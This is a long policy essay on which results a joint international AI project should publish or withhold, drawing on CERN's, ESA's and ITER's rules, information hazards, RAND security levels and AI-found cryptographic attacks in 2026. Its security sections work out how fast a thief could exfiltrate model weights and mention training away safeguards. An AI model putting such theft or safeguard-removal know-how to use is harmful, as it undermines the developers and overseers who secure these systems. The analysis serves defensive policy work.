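# What a Joint International AI Project Should Publish and What It Should Keep Secret

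## Joint AI projects and the question of publication

A joint AI project is an organisation in which several states jointly fund and govern the development of advanced AI. Advocates often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 to build particle accelerators too expensive for any one of them. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results. An AI project could not adopt that rule as easily, because some of its results would be as useful to thieves or hostile states as to scientists.

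The name "CERN for AI" covers many different plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined it as pooling many countries' and companies' resources into one civilian development effort, and conceded that this leaves a lot open. The definition does not specify which countries take part, how they make decisions, how anyone earns money from the results, or whether the project replaces private developers or works alongside them. The last two questions matter most for publication, and the answers to them distinguish three kinds of project.

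### Three kinds of joint project

A shared research laboratory would most closely resemble CERN. Member states would pay for data centres and staff, and scientists from many countries would use them to study AI, especially its safety. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, said such a laboratory might share tests of how robust models are, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful bias, which profit-driven companies may undersupply. The laboratory would probably not own the most capable models, so it would need access from companies to study them. Those companies would want to keep their data, designs and engineering knowledge private, so most of the secrets the laboratory held would be theirs.

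In a commercial consortium, states and perhaps companies hold shares in a joint developer that sells what it builds. Brundage mentions Intelsat as one possible analogy. From 1964 its member countries jointly owned a network of communications satellites, and each country's share roughly matched its use of the network. An AI consortium would build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and fund itself by selling it. Competitors would remain legal and could use any training method the consortium published for free. The consortium would therefore have a business motive to keep its methods secret, whether or not they were dangerous.

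Under a sole sanctioned project, the participating states ban everyone else from training AI above a set level. This removes most of the reason for business secrecy, since the project has no lawful competitors. The worry becomes covert projects, which develop AI secretly in breach of the agreement. A covert project would probably have far less computing power than the official one, but a published shortcut might make up part of the difference. The ban also leaves outsiders with no rival laboratories' models to compare, so the public would depend heavily on the official project's own account of its safety.

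Actual proposals mix these features. Under Brundage's own proposal, for instance, a coalition would start by working on security and safety and eventually build the most capable AI there is.

### What a project produces

Some of a joint project's output, such as papers and code, would resemble that of any laboratory. Papers describe methods and results so that other researchers can check and repeat them. Code prepares the data, trains the model and runs it.

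Other products are more specific to AI. An algorithmic insight is knowledge about how to train or run a model better. It is often short enough to remember, so a departing employee can take it without copying a file. An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It often yields a capability result, which is a finding about what models can do or how to make them able to do more. Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and modify it, including by training away its safeguards.

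These things do not all need the same treatment. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) made this point early, proposing a separate judgment for each aspect of development instead of a single scale from open to closed. Krakovna considered papers and data safer to share than code, because a reader could not easily rebuild the code from the paper. That ranking is now less reliable, because a human programmer had to do the rebuilding in 2016, and AI systems that write software have since made it faster to turn a description into a working program.

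Krakovna's other distinction, between technical and strategic information, has held up better. Technical information covers papers, data and code, while strategic information covers goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Krakovna argued that openness about strategy probably helps in both the short and the long run, whereas openness about technique helps at first but may later intensify a race. Brundage makes a similar distinction between keeping a joint project's weights secret and keeping the whole project secret. Because weights are only a list of numbers, keeping them secret is the same as keeping them secure. If the whole project is secret, fewer outsiders can criticise the security design, and other countries may think the project is an attempt to race ahead of them.

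### Why one rule does not fit everything

Open publication means release to anyone, without conditions on who reads or uses the material. It lets outsiders repeat the work, find mistakes and build on what holds up, so they need not take the developer's word for it. John Ioannidis, who studies research practice at Stanford University, thinks that much of the AI industry now asks the public to take its word. Ioannidis and colleagues searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had reached a valuation above a billion dollars between 1998 and 2025. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reported that more than half had never led a paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of all citations in the sample, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical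 reports, where companies now put much of their research, so it understates how much they publish. It also doesn't measure whether outsiders can verify the research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argued that the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to test its claims.

The case for secrecy starts from the fact that nobody can take a publication back or choose who reads it. A published result that helps a university is also available to criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services. Specialists use the nuclear policy term "proliferation" for the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it.

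A hypothetical case shows how the two arguments can conflict. Researchers at a joint project find a cheap way to score every step of a model's reasoning during training, where developers had previously scored only the final answer. The method can be described in two pages. Models trained this way make up fewer false justifications, so people can supervise them more easily. They also become better at mathematics, programming and planning cyberattacks.

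If the project publishes everything, careful developers can make their own models more honest, and academics can test whether the models reason soundly or have only learned to write convincing steps. But a covert project can read the same two pages and make its models more capable, whether or not it cares about honesty. If the project publishes nothing, the covert project has to discover or steal the method, but every lawful developer goes on training models the old way, and nobody outside can examine the claim that the new method makes models safer. Publishing only "safety" results and withholding "capability" results does not help, because this result is both.

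Structured access is a compromise in which outsiders use or study a model through a controlled channel without ever receiving its weights. It would let the academics in the example do some of their testing, but it would not help a developer who wants to adopt the method.

Companies and their outside evaluators already argue over cases like this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property. This overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

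### What companies have held back since 2025

The leading laboratories once published far more freely. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper that competitors used without paying Google. In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The new policy included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. In the extract on Slashdot, a current researcher says, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

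The motive seems to have been largely commercial. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither kind of paper is an obvious danger to the public, and a customer or regulator would want to read both.

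Developers also published safety documents later or with less detail. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public three weeks before it released a six-page model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the card gave no substantive detail about external evaluations. Google DeepMind defended its conduct.

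By 2026 companies could also cite danger as a reason to withhold a model. That April, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview without a general release because of its hacking ability. According to aicentral's *The Zero-Day Monster*, the model went to twelve partner organisations and about forty other groups that maintain critical software.

Later that year, Anthropic disclosed two sets of cryptographic findings in different ways. In July its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The findings affected no system in production, and Anthropic released the full technical details of the HAWK attack with demonstration code. In December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies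 had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but urged everyone to move faster to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. They set out no general rule for such cases, but the likely reason for the difference is that an attacker could do little with a break in HAWK and a good deal with a break in cryptography that people depend on every day.

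Some unreleased AI models may remain unreleased. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it.

The limits also cover what other people may reveal. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The parties discussed having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Employees face restrictions too. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound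 Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind want release from non-disclosure agreements so that they can discuss AI risks openly.

### Governments and the Manchester Compact

Governments have begun to take part in these decisions, sometimes also in secret. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, before the December statement, AI companies had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or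 pulled back several. If so, somebody outside the companies does check their models, but the public cannot tell what the agency tests for or how well.

Britain has proposed a more public arrangement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

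- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, are open about what they know, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) gives the G20 summit of November 2027 as the target for agreement, though Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards sooner.

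Under the Compact, companies would go on building the models and governments would agree on how to monitor them, so it would not create a joint AI project. Its disclosure guardrail covers risks and incidents, but the announcement leaves open how much a developer must reveal about the methods behind them. A full account of a newly found risk could help the bad actors the fourth guardrail is meant to keep out, so whoever drafts the standards will face the same problem that the two-page training trick posed.

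Agreement is far from certain. In September the G20 members backed an American preference for using existing regulators rather than creating new AI watchdogs, but TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) noted that large differences over oversight and safety remained. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

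A joint project would have to make the same choices as the companies, but with several governments involved, each with its own industries and intelligence services. It would have to decide what to publish and which member states, staff and outside researchers may see the rest. It would also have to determine whether anyone outside can still check that the project is safe when part of the evidence is secret.

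## What CERN's publication rule says and why CERN can keep it

CERN has had a duty to publish since 1954, and has since hosted scientists from pairs of hostile countries, such as India and Pakistan or Iran and the United States. Whether a joint AI project could follow the same rule depends on what the rule covers and why particle physicists have found it so easy to obey.

### The wording of Article II

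The rule comes from Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The article commits member states to work together on nuclear science "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related research. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and its experimental and theoretical results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available".

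The next paragraph confines CERN's laboratories to high-energy particles and cosmic rays, which rules out the reactor work that "nuclear research" might otherwise have included. The member states can add programmes by a two-thirds majority, but only within those limits.

The founders had reasons to keep the subject narrow. In 1950 the American physicist I. I. Rabi urged Europeans to set up a joint laboratory. Rabi had helped to found Brookhaven, an American laboratory with both an accelerator and a research reactor, but did not want Europe to copy it. According to Physics Today's *I. I. Rabi and the birth of CERN*, he insisted that the association between reactors and atomic power would undermine any European collaboration. The historian John Krige adds a diplomatic reason in *CERN's early history revisited*. A reactor, which the French were promoting, would have excluded West Germany, and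 Krige argues that Rabi wanted to bring West German physics back into European science. So when the founders promised to publish everything, they had already left out the most sensitive part of nuclear physics.

The military clause concerns the purpose of CERN's work. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, thinks the French text is clearer than the English, since it commits CERN to refrain from any activity for military purposes (in a chapter of Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues' *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, 2025). Neither version forbids research that an army might one day find useful.

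CERN applies the clause to its partners too. Ellis recalls a promising meeting that ended early after the hosts said they worked on military lasers. CERN also turned down an institute that worked on ballistic missiles. It does collaborate with some institutes that have military departments, as long as a fence across the campus separates those departments from the civilian ones. About 12,000 outside researchers use CERN, and Ellis concedes that it is hard to monitor whether they all respect its peaceful mission.

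CERN's duty to publish makes its rule against military work easier to believe. Because every result must be published, a member state would struggle to use the laboratory for secret weapons research, and the other members know this. A joint AI project that kept many of its results secret would need another way to reassure its members.

"Generally available" also means available to non-members. In 2023, CERN's governing Council decided to let its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes expire in 2024. Physicists at those institutes lost their place in the experiments but can still read the papers.

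Article II sets no deadline for publication and makes no exception for security. Article III allows a member state to withhold information it has if it thinks that handing it over would harm its security, but CERN has no matching right to withhold what it discovers itself. Every member state must accept any amendment in writing, so one government could block an attempt to weaken the publication rule.

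### What counts as a result

The Convention doesn't define "results", but the word applies to "experimental and theoretical work". A measurement of a particle's mass is plainly a result. An employee's bank details are not, and CERN protects them as personal data, along with personnel records and video-surveillance footage (CERN, 2026). Passwords and alarm systems also fall outside the rule, because they protect the experiments and aren't findings from them.

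The publication rule also mostly leaves out contractors' secrets. If a company builds magnets for CERN using a private manufacturing process, the process is the company's work. The standard contract terms in CERN (2023) restate the duty to make research available, but they also require contractors to keep confidential information secret for five years after they receive it.

Inventions made at CERN are harder to classify. CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) calls know-how, inventions, software and designs "technologies". When researchers report a technology that industry might use, they should not make it public until CERN has decided how to protect it. CERN tells the inventor within four weeks whether it will seek a patent. CERN can keep know-how confidential if it has no other way to protect it. When CERN does research for a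 company, it may delay publishing scientific results while someone applies for a patent. If earning money conflicts with spreading a technology, the policy gives priority to spreading it.

In practice, CERN publishes what it learns about particles and has more freedom to decide whether to publish what it learns about building equipment. That division works because the particles are separate from the equipment used to study them, whereas in an AI laboratory the model is both the equipment and the object of study.

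### How CERN releases its work

CERN publishes its papers first. *Open Access to Publications* requires staff to make all their peer-reviewed primary research articles free to read, with a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt them if they credit the authors. Experimental physicists need approval from a director or department head before submitting a paper to a journal. An AI laboratory could add a check for dangerous content at that stage without changing the rest of the process.

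Software is usually open as well. CERN (2022) committed to open-source release "wherever possible", and CERN has since agreed to make it the default.

Collision data take longer. CERN (2020) sorts the data from its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, into four levels:

- Data that support a published result come out with the paper.
- Simplified samples for teaching come out on a schedule that each experiment chooses.
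- Reconstructed data, which researchers can use for new analyses, should start to come out within five years of the end of a run. An experiment may hold back data that its members are still analysing, and it releases the full set when the collaboration closes.
- Raw data stay inside, apart from samples.

ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, releases a quarter of a run's data five years after the run ends, according to ATLAS's *CERN Open Data Policy*. The delay gives the people who built and understand the detector time to use the data first. CERN keeps the full raw data because outsiders lack the computing resources and detailed knowledge of the detector to make much use of them. A joint AI project would have the opposite reason to keep its model weights, since outsiders could use them almost at once.

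CERN relies on contracts to prevent misuse, and none of these delays exists for that purpose. CERN's intellectual property policy rules out any transfer of technology for military applications. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that a contract is needed to prohibit military use because publishing a technology cannot do so by itself.

CERN's openness therefore limits its own military ban. A weapons designer may use a CERN paper as freely as a student may. The same goes for its open-source software, because the standard definition of open source excludes licences that forbid particular fields of use. CERN can ban military use by the companies that sign its licences, but it gives up that control over anything it publishes. This matters little when the publication is a measurement of the Higgs boson. It would matter much more if the publication taught readers how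 to build a better hacking system, and the people most likely to misuse it would be the least likely to sign a contract.

### ESA and ITER allow some delay

The European Space Agency (ESA) has a looser publication rule. *Article III* of its convention, which the Japanese space agency (JAXA) reproduces, requires ESA to make scientific results widely available "after prior use by the scientists responsible for the experiments". A team that has spent years building an instrument for a satellite can therefore study the data before its rivals see them. Under ESA's *Rules on Information, Data and Intellectual Property* (2014), ESA and the instrument's provider agree on how long this period of prior use lasts, taking into account how much the provider contributed and how complex the data are.

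Inventions get more protection. A contractor can ask ESA to withhold technical information for up to twelve months while it prepares a patent application. After the contractor files, ESA normally keeps the details confidential until the patent office publishes the application, or for at least eighteen months. Member states may use ESA's own inventions free of charge, a members-first approach that Intelsat also took. Before ESA transfers its own technology outside the member states, it needs permission from a special board, which must consider the agency's peaceful purposes. The rules also provide for classified information whose release could damage a member's security.

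ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, has a rule between the two. *Article 10 Information and Intellectual Property* requires ITER to make scientific results widely available "after a reasonable period of time", so that it can first obtain "appropriate protection" for them.

A treaty can therefore include a duty to publish and still permit delay. But ESA and ITER delay publication so that scientists can get credit and inventors can get patents, and those reasons end once the scientists finish their paper or the patent office publishes the application. A dangerous AI method might stay dangerous for one year or for twenty, and nobody could say in advance how long. A project that used ITER's wording to keep such a method secret for a decade would be stretching a patent rule beyond its purpose.

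### Does the case for openness carry over to AI?

A supporter of CERN's rule could argue that CERN can publish everything because its results have little direct value for war or crime, nobody can cheaply copy the machine that produced them, and the member states gain more from shared credit than they would from exclusive use. The supporter could add that a joint AI project would be like CERN in all these ways, so it could publish everything too.

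A result with some military value might still be safe to publish if only the owner of a giant accelerator could use it, and a machine that anyone could copy would be little worry if it were harmless. The comparison with CERN is less useful when a result is both dangerous and easy to use.

Some AI results do have direct value for attackers, such as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in working cryptography. Governments also treat AI as a military technology. According to Altmann and colleagues, the European Commission's 2025 rearmament plan emphasises AI's contribution to offensive as well as defensive purposes. An AI project that refused partners as strictly as CERN does would also have fewer companies to work with, because several leading developers have taken defence contracts.

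Supporters of CERN's rule can reply that CERN's own work carries some risk too. Its staff reported 91 new technologies to its knowledge-transfer group in 2016 alone, and CERN's ban on military transfers suggests that armies could use some of them. The risk only has to be small enough, and for much AI research it probably is. A study showing that a model treats job applicants unfairly gives little help to an attacker. For the riskier research, supporters could follow Rabi and leave the dangerous subject out. An AI laboratory could study safety, fairness and reliability without training frontier models, much as CERN studied particles without building a reactor.

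This is the best defence of the rule, but it would require the laboratory to give up building the most capable AI, which is the main purpose of several proposals that use CERN's name. The limits on its research would also be harder to enforce than CERN's, because a training method that researchers test on a small, harmless model may also work on a large one, whereas anyone can see whether a laboratory has a reactor.

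Cost is a weaker barrier to copying an AI project than to copying CERN. Few organisations can afford the data centre needed to train a frontier model, just as few could afford a 27-kilometre collider. But reading about the Higgs boson doesn't help a physicist build a collider, whereas someone who downloads a trained model's weights can use the model without paying to train it, and on far less hardware. Publishing algorithmic insights also makes the next training run cheaper for everyone who reads about them. And much AI hardware can be bought or rented, while CERN's magnets are custom-made.

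A supporter could answer that an AI project can publish papers and keep its weights, just as CERN publishes papers and keeps its accelerator. That seems right, and it removes one of the largest dangers, but papers can still reveal algorithmic insights. In his chapter for Altmann and colleagues, Alexander Glazov, a physicist at the German research centre DESY, argues for openness by citing the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose design could greatly reduce electricity costs. That saving is a public benefit, but people running a covert project can also use a published method for reducing computing power, and they save just as much as everybody else.

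If French and German physicists discover a particle together, both countries get credit, and neither loses anything when a Japanese physicist reads the paper. But a cheaper way to train AI is worth more to a company or an army while its rivals don't have it. ESA has faced a milder form of this problem. In 1989 it adopted rules that emphasised giving member states and their nationals free access to the information it had paid for. ESA later concluded that this had not made European industry more competitive, as it had hoped it would, and in 2001 it began to encourage contractors to protect and license their work. Members of an AI project would have far more money at stake, so they would probably press for the same change sooner.

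Supporters of openness have a good argument for sharing safety methods. A country that invents a better way to keep AI under control gains when other countries use it, because an accident abroad could hurt people at home. The country may benefit more from wide use than from exclusive use. But some safety methods also make models more capable, like the training method that scores each step of a model's reasoning.

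CERN's rule would therefore suit a shared research laboratory that does not train frontier AI and has few dangerous results. A project that trains frontier AI could still adopt parts of the rule. For instance, it could publish audited accounts and annual reports, as CERN's Council must, while keeping its training methods secret.

### A method that halves the cost of training

Suppose several states found a joint AI laboratory and copy Article II into its charter, replacing "nuclear research" with "research on artificial intelligence". Its scientists then find a way to train a model of any given ability for half the usual cost. A covert project with $1 billion could use the method to train a model that used to cost $2 billion, so the director wants to keep it secret. May the laboratory lawfully do so?

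The director's lawyers would find it hard to deny that the method is a result of "experimental and theoretical work", because the scientists found it by doing experiments and how to train AI is a central part of what an AI laboratory studies. They might first argue that it is a process and not a "result", since CERN treats processes and know-how as technologies and can keep some of them confidential. That argument might succeed if CERN's engineers found a cheaper way to wind magnets, because magnets are only a means of studying particles. It would have a better chance at the AI laboratory if the charter limited the laboratory to research on AI safety, since the lawyers could then call the training method a by-product.

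They might next try a limited release. "Otherwise made generally available" leaves some choice about the form, so the laboratory could perhaps license the method to anyone who agreed not to use it for military purposes. But giving it only to member governments, or to a few companies that had passed a security check, would not make it generally available. A patent would satisfy the charter but defeat the director's purpose, because the patent office would publish the details, and a covert project already breaking an international agreement would not worry about infringing a patent.

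The security exception in CERN's Convention would not help either, because it protects only information that member states hold. A member state whose national laboratory discovered the method could lawfully keep it secret, while the joint laboratory could not. This could give governments a reason to do their most sensitive work at home, where the other members could not see it.

The military clause is no better as a defence for withholding research, because it concerns the purpose of the laboratory's own activities. The director could say that publication would help foreign armies and that the laboratory must have no concern with military work. But CERN publishes its research knowing that it cannot control who uses it, and nobody regards that as military work.

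The director's strongest argument is that Article II sets no deadline and that CERN itself waits years before it releases some collision data. The laboratory could reasonably take some months to check the method, apply for a patent or warn governments, but it could not use the missing deadline to wait forever. Lawyers read a treaty in good faith and in the light of its purpose, and a duty to publish would mean nothing if the laboratory could always postpone it.

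So the laboratory could probably delay publication, but it could not lawfully keep the method secret for good. The result would be much the same under ITER's wording, which allows delay only for legal protection. ESA's director would have somewhat more discretion, since staff need permission to publish work on unpublished agency activities and the rules treat highly sensitive programme documents as confidential. But the convention's duty to make scientific results widely available would still apply.

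States that want a joint AI project to withhold such methods should therefore write the exception into the treaty before they sign it. If the treaty also copied CERN's amendment rule, adding an exception later would require the consent of every member, including any member whose own companies were waiting for the method to be published.

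## When an AI result is hazardous and what keeping it secret takes

States that want their joint AI project to withhold dangerous results must define "dangerous" in the treaty, or the project could use the exception to hide anything. They also need to know whether the project could keep a dangerous result secret, which is much harder for some results than for others.

### Danger to the public and loss to the owner

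Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out a potent idea that people could already have found.

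Model weights are a data hazard, because using them requires the exact numbers. The technique of scoring every step of a model's reasoning is an idea hazard, because two pages are enough to explain it. If a joint project published its paper on the technique but withheld the code, most of the danger would remain.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers harm to anyone, and his categories include the risk that competitors will obtain a firm's intellectual property. A leaked trade secret can therefore be an information hazard, but the public may lose nothing from the leak and may even get a cheaper product. A treaty should treat harm to a firm separately from harm to the public. It could allow a short delay in publication for commercial reasons, as ESA does for patents, and reserve longer secrecy for results that endanger the public.

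One way to tell a hazardous result from a commercially sensitive one is to imagine who might read it. A rival that obeys the law and follows every safety rule can take customers from the project but is unlikely to hurt anyone else, whereas a criminal gang could hurt a great many people. Google DeepMind's unflattering findings about Google's own models would help only the rival, while a flaw in hospital software would mainly help the gang. A method that halves the cost of training would help both, so its owner can truthfully call it dangerous while keeping it secret for the money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research institute RAND, warns that leaked insights could erode technological leads and "in some cases" make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. A publication rule needs to identify those cases.

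The owner of an AI result is a poor judge of whether it is hazardous, because a reputation for dangerous discoveries can be worth money. In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company, Anthropic in most versions, had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that much of the internet uses. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday. Investors seem to have welcomed the rumour, though nothing suggests that Anthropic started it.

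Governments can have a similar conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that learns of a weakness in a cipher can exploit it to read foreign messages, so it may want to keep the weakness secret for longer than public safety requires.

### Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Even a result that could hurt the public may be worth publishing if it helps people protect themselves. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed asking whether publication would help attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would discover the result on their own, whether an adequate defence exists, and how quickly defenders can put it in place.

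Suppose researchers find a flaw in a widely used program. Defenders need six months to replace the program once they know about the flaw, and attackers need one month to turn a published description into a working attack. If the researchers publish today, users are exposed for five months. If attackers would need two years to find and exploit the flaw on their own, the researchers can warn defenders privately and publish six months later, and no users are exposed. If attackers would need only three months, the private warning still cuts the exposure from five months to three.

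If attackers already know about the flaw, secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant. A private warning works only if it reaches the people who need it without reaching attackers, which is feasible for a dozen software companies but not for ten million users.

In computer security, disclosure often favours defenders, because a company can write one fix and send it to everybody. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking that it fits their own field. For much AI research, it doesn't. If a joint project publishes a cheaper way to train models, no software update can stop a covert project from using it. The method would have to stay secret indefinitely, and secrecy would mainly delay its use by others until someone else discovers it.

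The test is also harder to apply when the two sides want the same thing. A careful developer and a covert project, for example, would both use the cheaper training method to build a more capable model. The joint project would have to estimate how much good careful developers would do with the method, and whether this would protect anyone from the covert project. The estimate is easier for a purely defensive result, such as a way to detect stolen weights, and usually favours publication.

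### The five security levels

A decision to keep something secret is only as effective as the security behind it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. A developer at SL3 can probably stop a criminal gang but should expect to lose its weights if a leading state makes a serious attempt. The budgets below are RAND's rough figures for a single operation. RAND leaves developers to decide which assets need which level, so the last column gives only one plausible match for a joint project.

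| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | What a joint project might protect at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Papers and code awaiting release |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Routine drafts and internal tools |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Companies' trade secrets and unrepaired software flaws |
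| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Weights of capable models that are behind the frontier |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Frontier weights and attacks on working cryptography |

The right level depends on who would want the asset and how badly. A joint project that held the world's most capable model would be an obvious target for the states it left out, so SL4 would probably not be enough for its weights. It could protect a study of biased hiring at SL1, because the study will soon be public. Applying SL5 to everything would slow the scientists down and divert the guards' attention to files that nobody wants to steal.

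SL5, the top security level, is still more of a goal than a working practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for it. The standard aims for defences that "could plausibly thwart" operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, but the people writing it cannot know exactly what such an attacker can do.

### Why ideas are harder to keep than weights

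Model weights are easier to guard because they are so large. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Suppose the project limits the data leaving its data centre to 1 megabyte per second. The model could still answer a great many users, because 1 megabyte holds well over 100,000 words of text. But a thief who had broken into the network would need 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to send out the weights, even if the thief used the whole allowance and nobody noticed.

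The thief could shorten this by storing each number less precisely. At half a byte per number, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and takes just under six days, though the stolen model would probably work somewhat worse. A more patient thief might use only a tenth of the allowance to avoid suspicion, and would need about 230 days for the full-size file. The limit gives the guards days or months to catch the theft, though it doesn't make theft impossible.

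It works only if it covers every copy of the weights. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the project would also need locked server rooms and searches at the door. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

The same limit does almost nothing to protect an idea. A description of an algorithm might take 20 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 words, and would leave the data centre in 0.02 seconds. To stretch that to 23 days, the project would have to cut the limit to one character every 100 seconds. Even then, an employee who remembers the algorithm could reveal it without sending any data out.

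RAND's report on algorithmic insights reaches a similar conclusion. It lists 44 ways to steal an insight, and says some insights could leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people, so the project cannot secure them all in one place. RAND proposed five security levels for insights, separate from those for weights but matched to the same five kinds of attacker.

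Protecting an idea therefore mostly means controlling people. The project can check employees' backgrounds, tell each team only what it needs to know, and restrict what people discuss with outsiders or do after they leave. These measures hinder research. If one team knows why a training run failed and another knows how to fix it, a rule against talking may keep them from solving the problem. Fewer colleagues will also see each result, so mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

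Stolen ideas and stolen weights also do different kinds of damage. Someone who steals the weights can use the model at once, but it will fall behind as developers build better ones. Using a stolen idea still takes chips and skilled staff, but the thief can apply it to every later model too. A joint project might reasonably plan to keep its weights secret for as long as they remain dangerous. For its best ideas, it would be safer to assume that secrecy will give the project a limited head start, and to plan how to use that time.

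### The HAWK attack

Cryptography provided several real tests of these ideas in 2026, when AI models found weaknesses in systems at very different stages of use. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was not yet in use. A team that included Leiden researchers had designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

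Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published a full paper with demonstration code and posted the finding to NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later, but they had already had weeks to check the mathematics, as Qtonic Quantum, a newsletter on quantum security, pointed out.

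For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security but removed much of HAWK's appeal, so the designers' best defence was to drop the scheme before anyone depended on it.

This is an easy case for publication. HAWK had no users to attack, and defenders learned of the weakness in time to choose something else. Secrecy would also have been hard to maintain, because others with a similar model could probably have repeated the work. It took the model only 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher who guided it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

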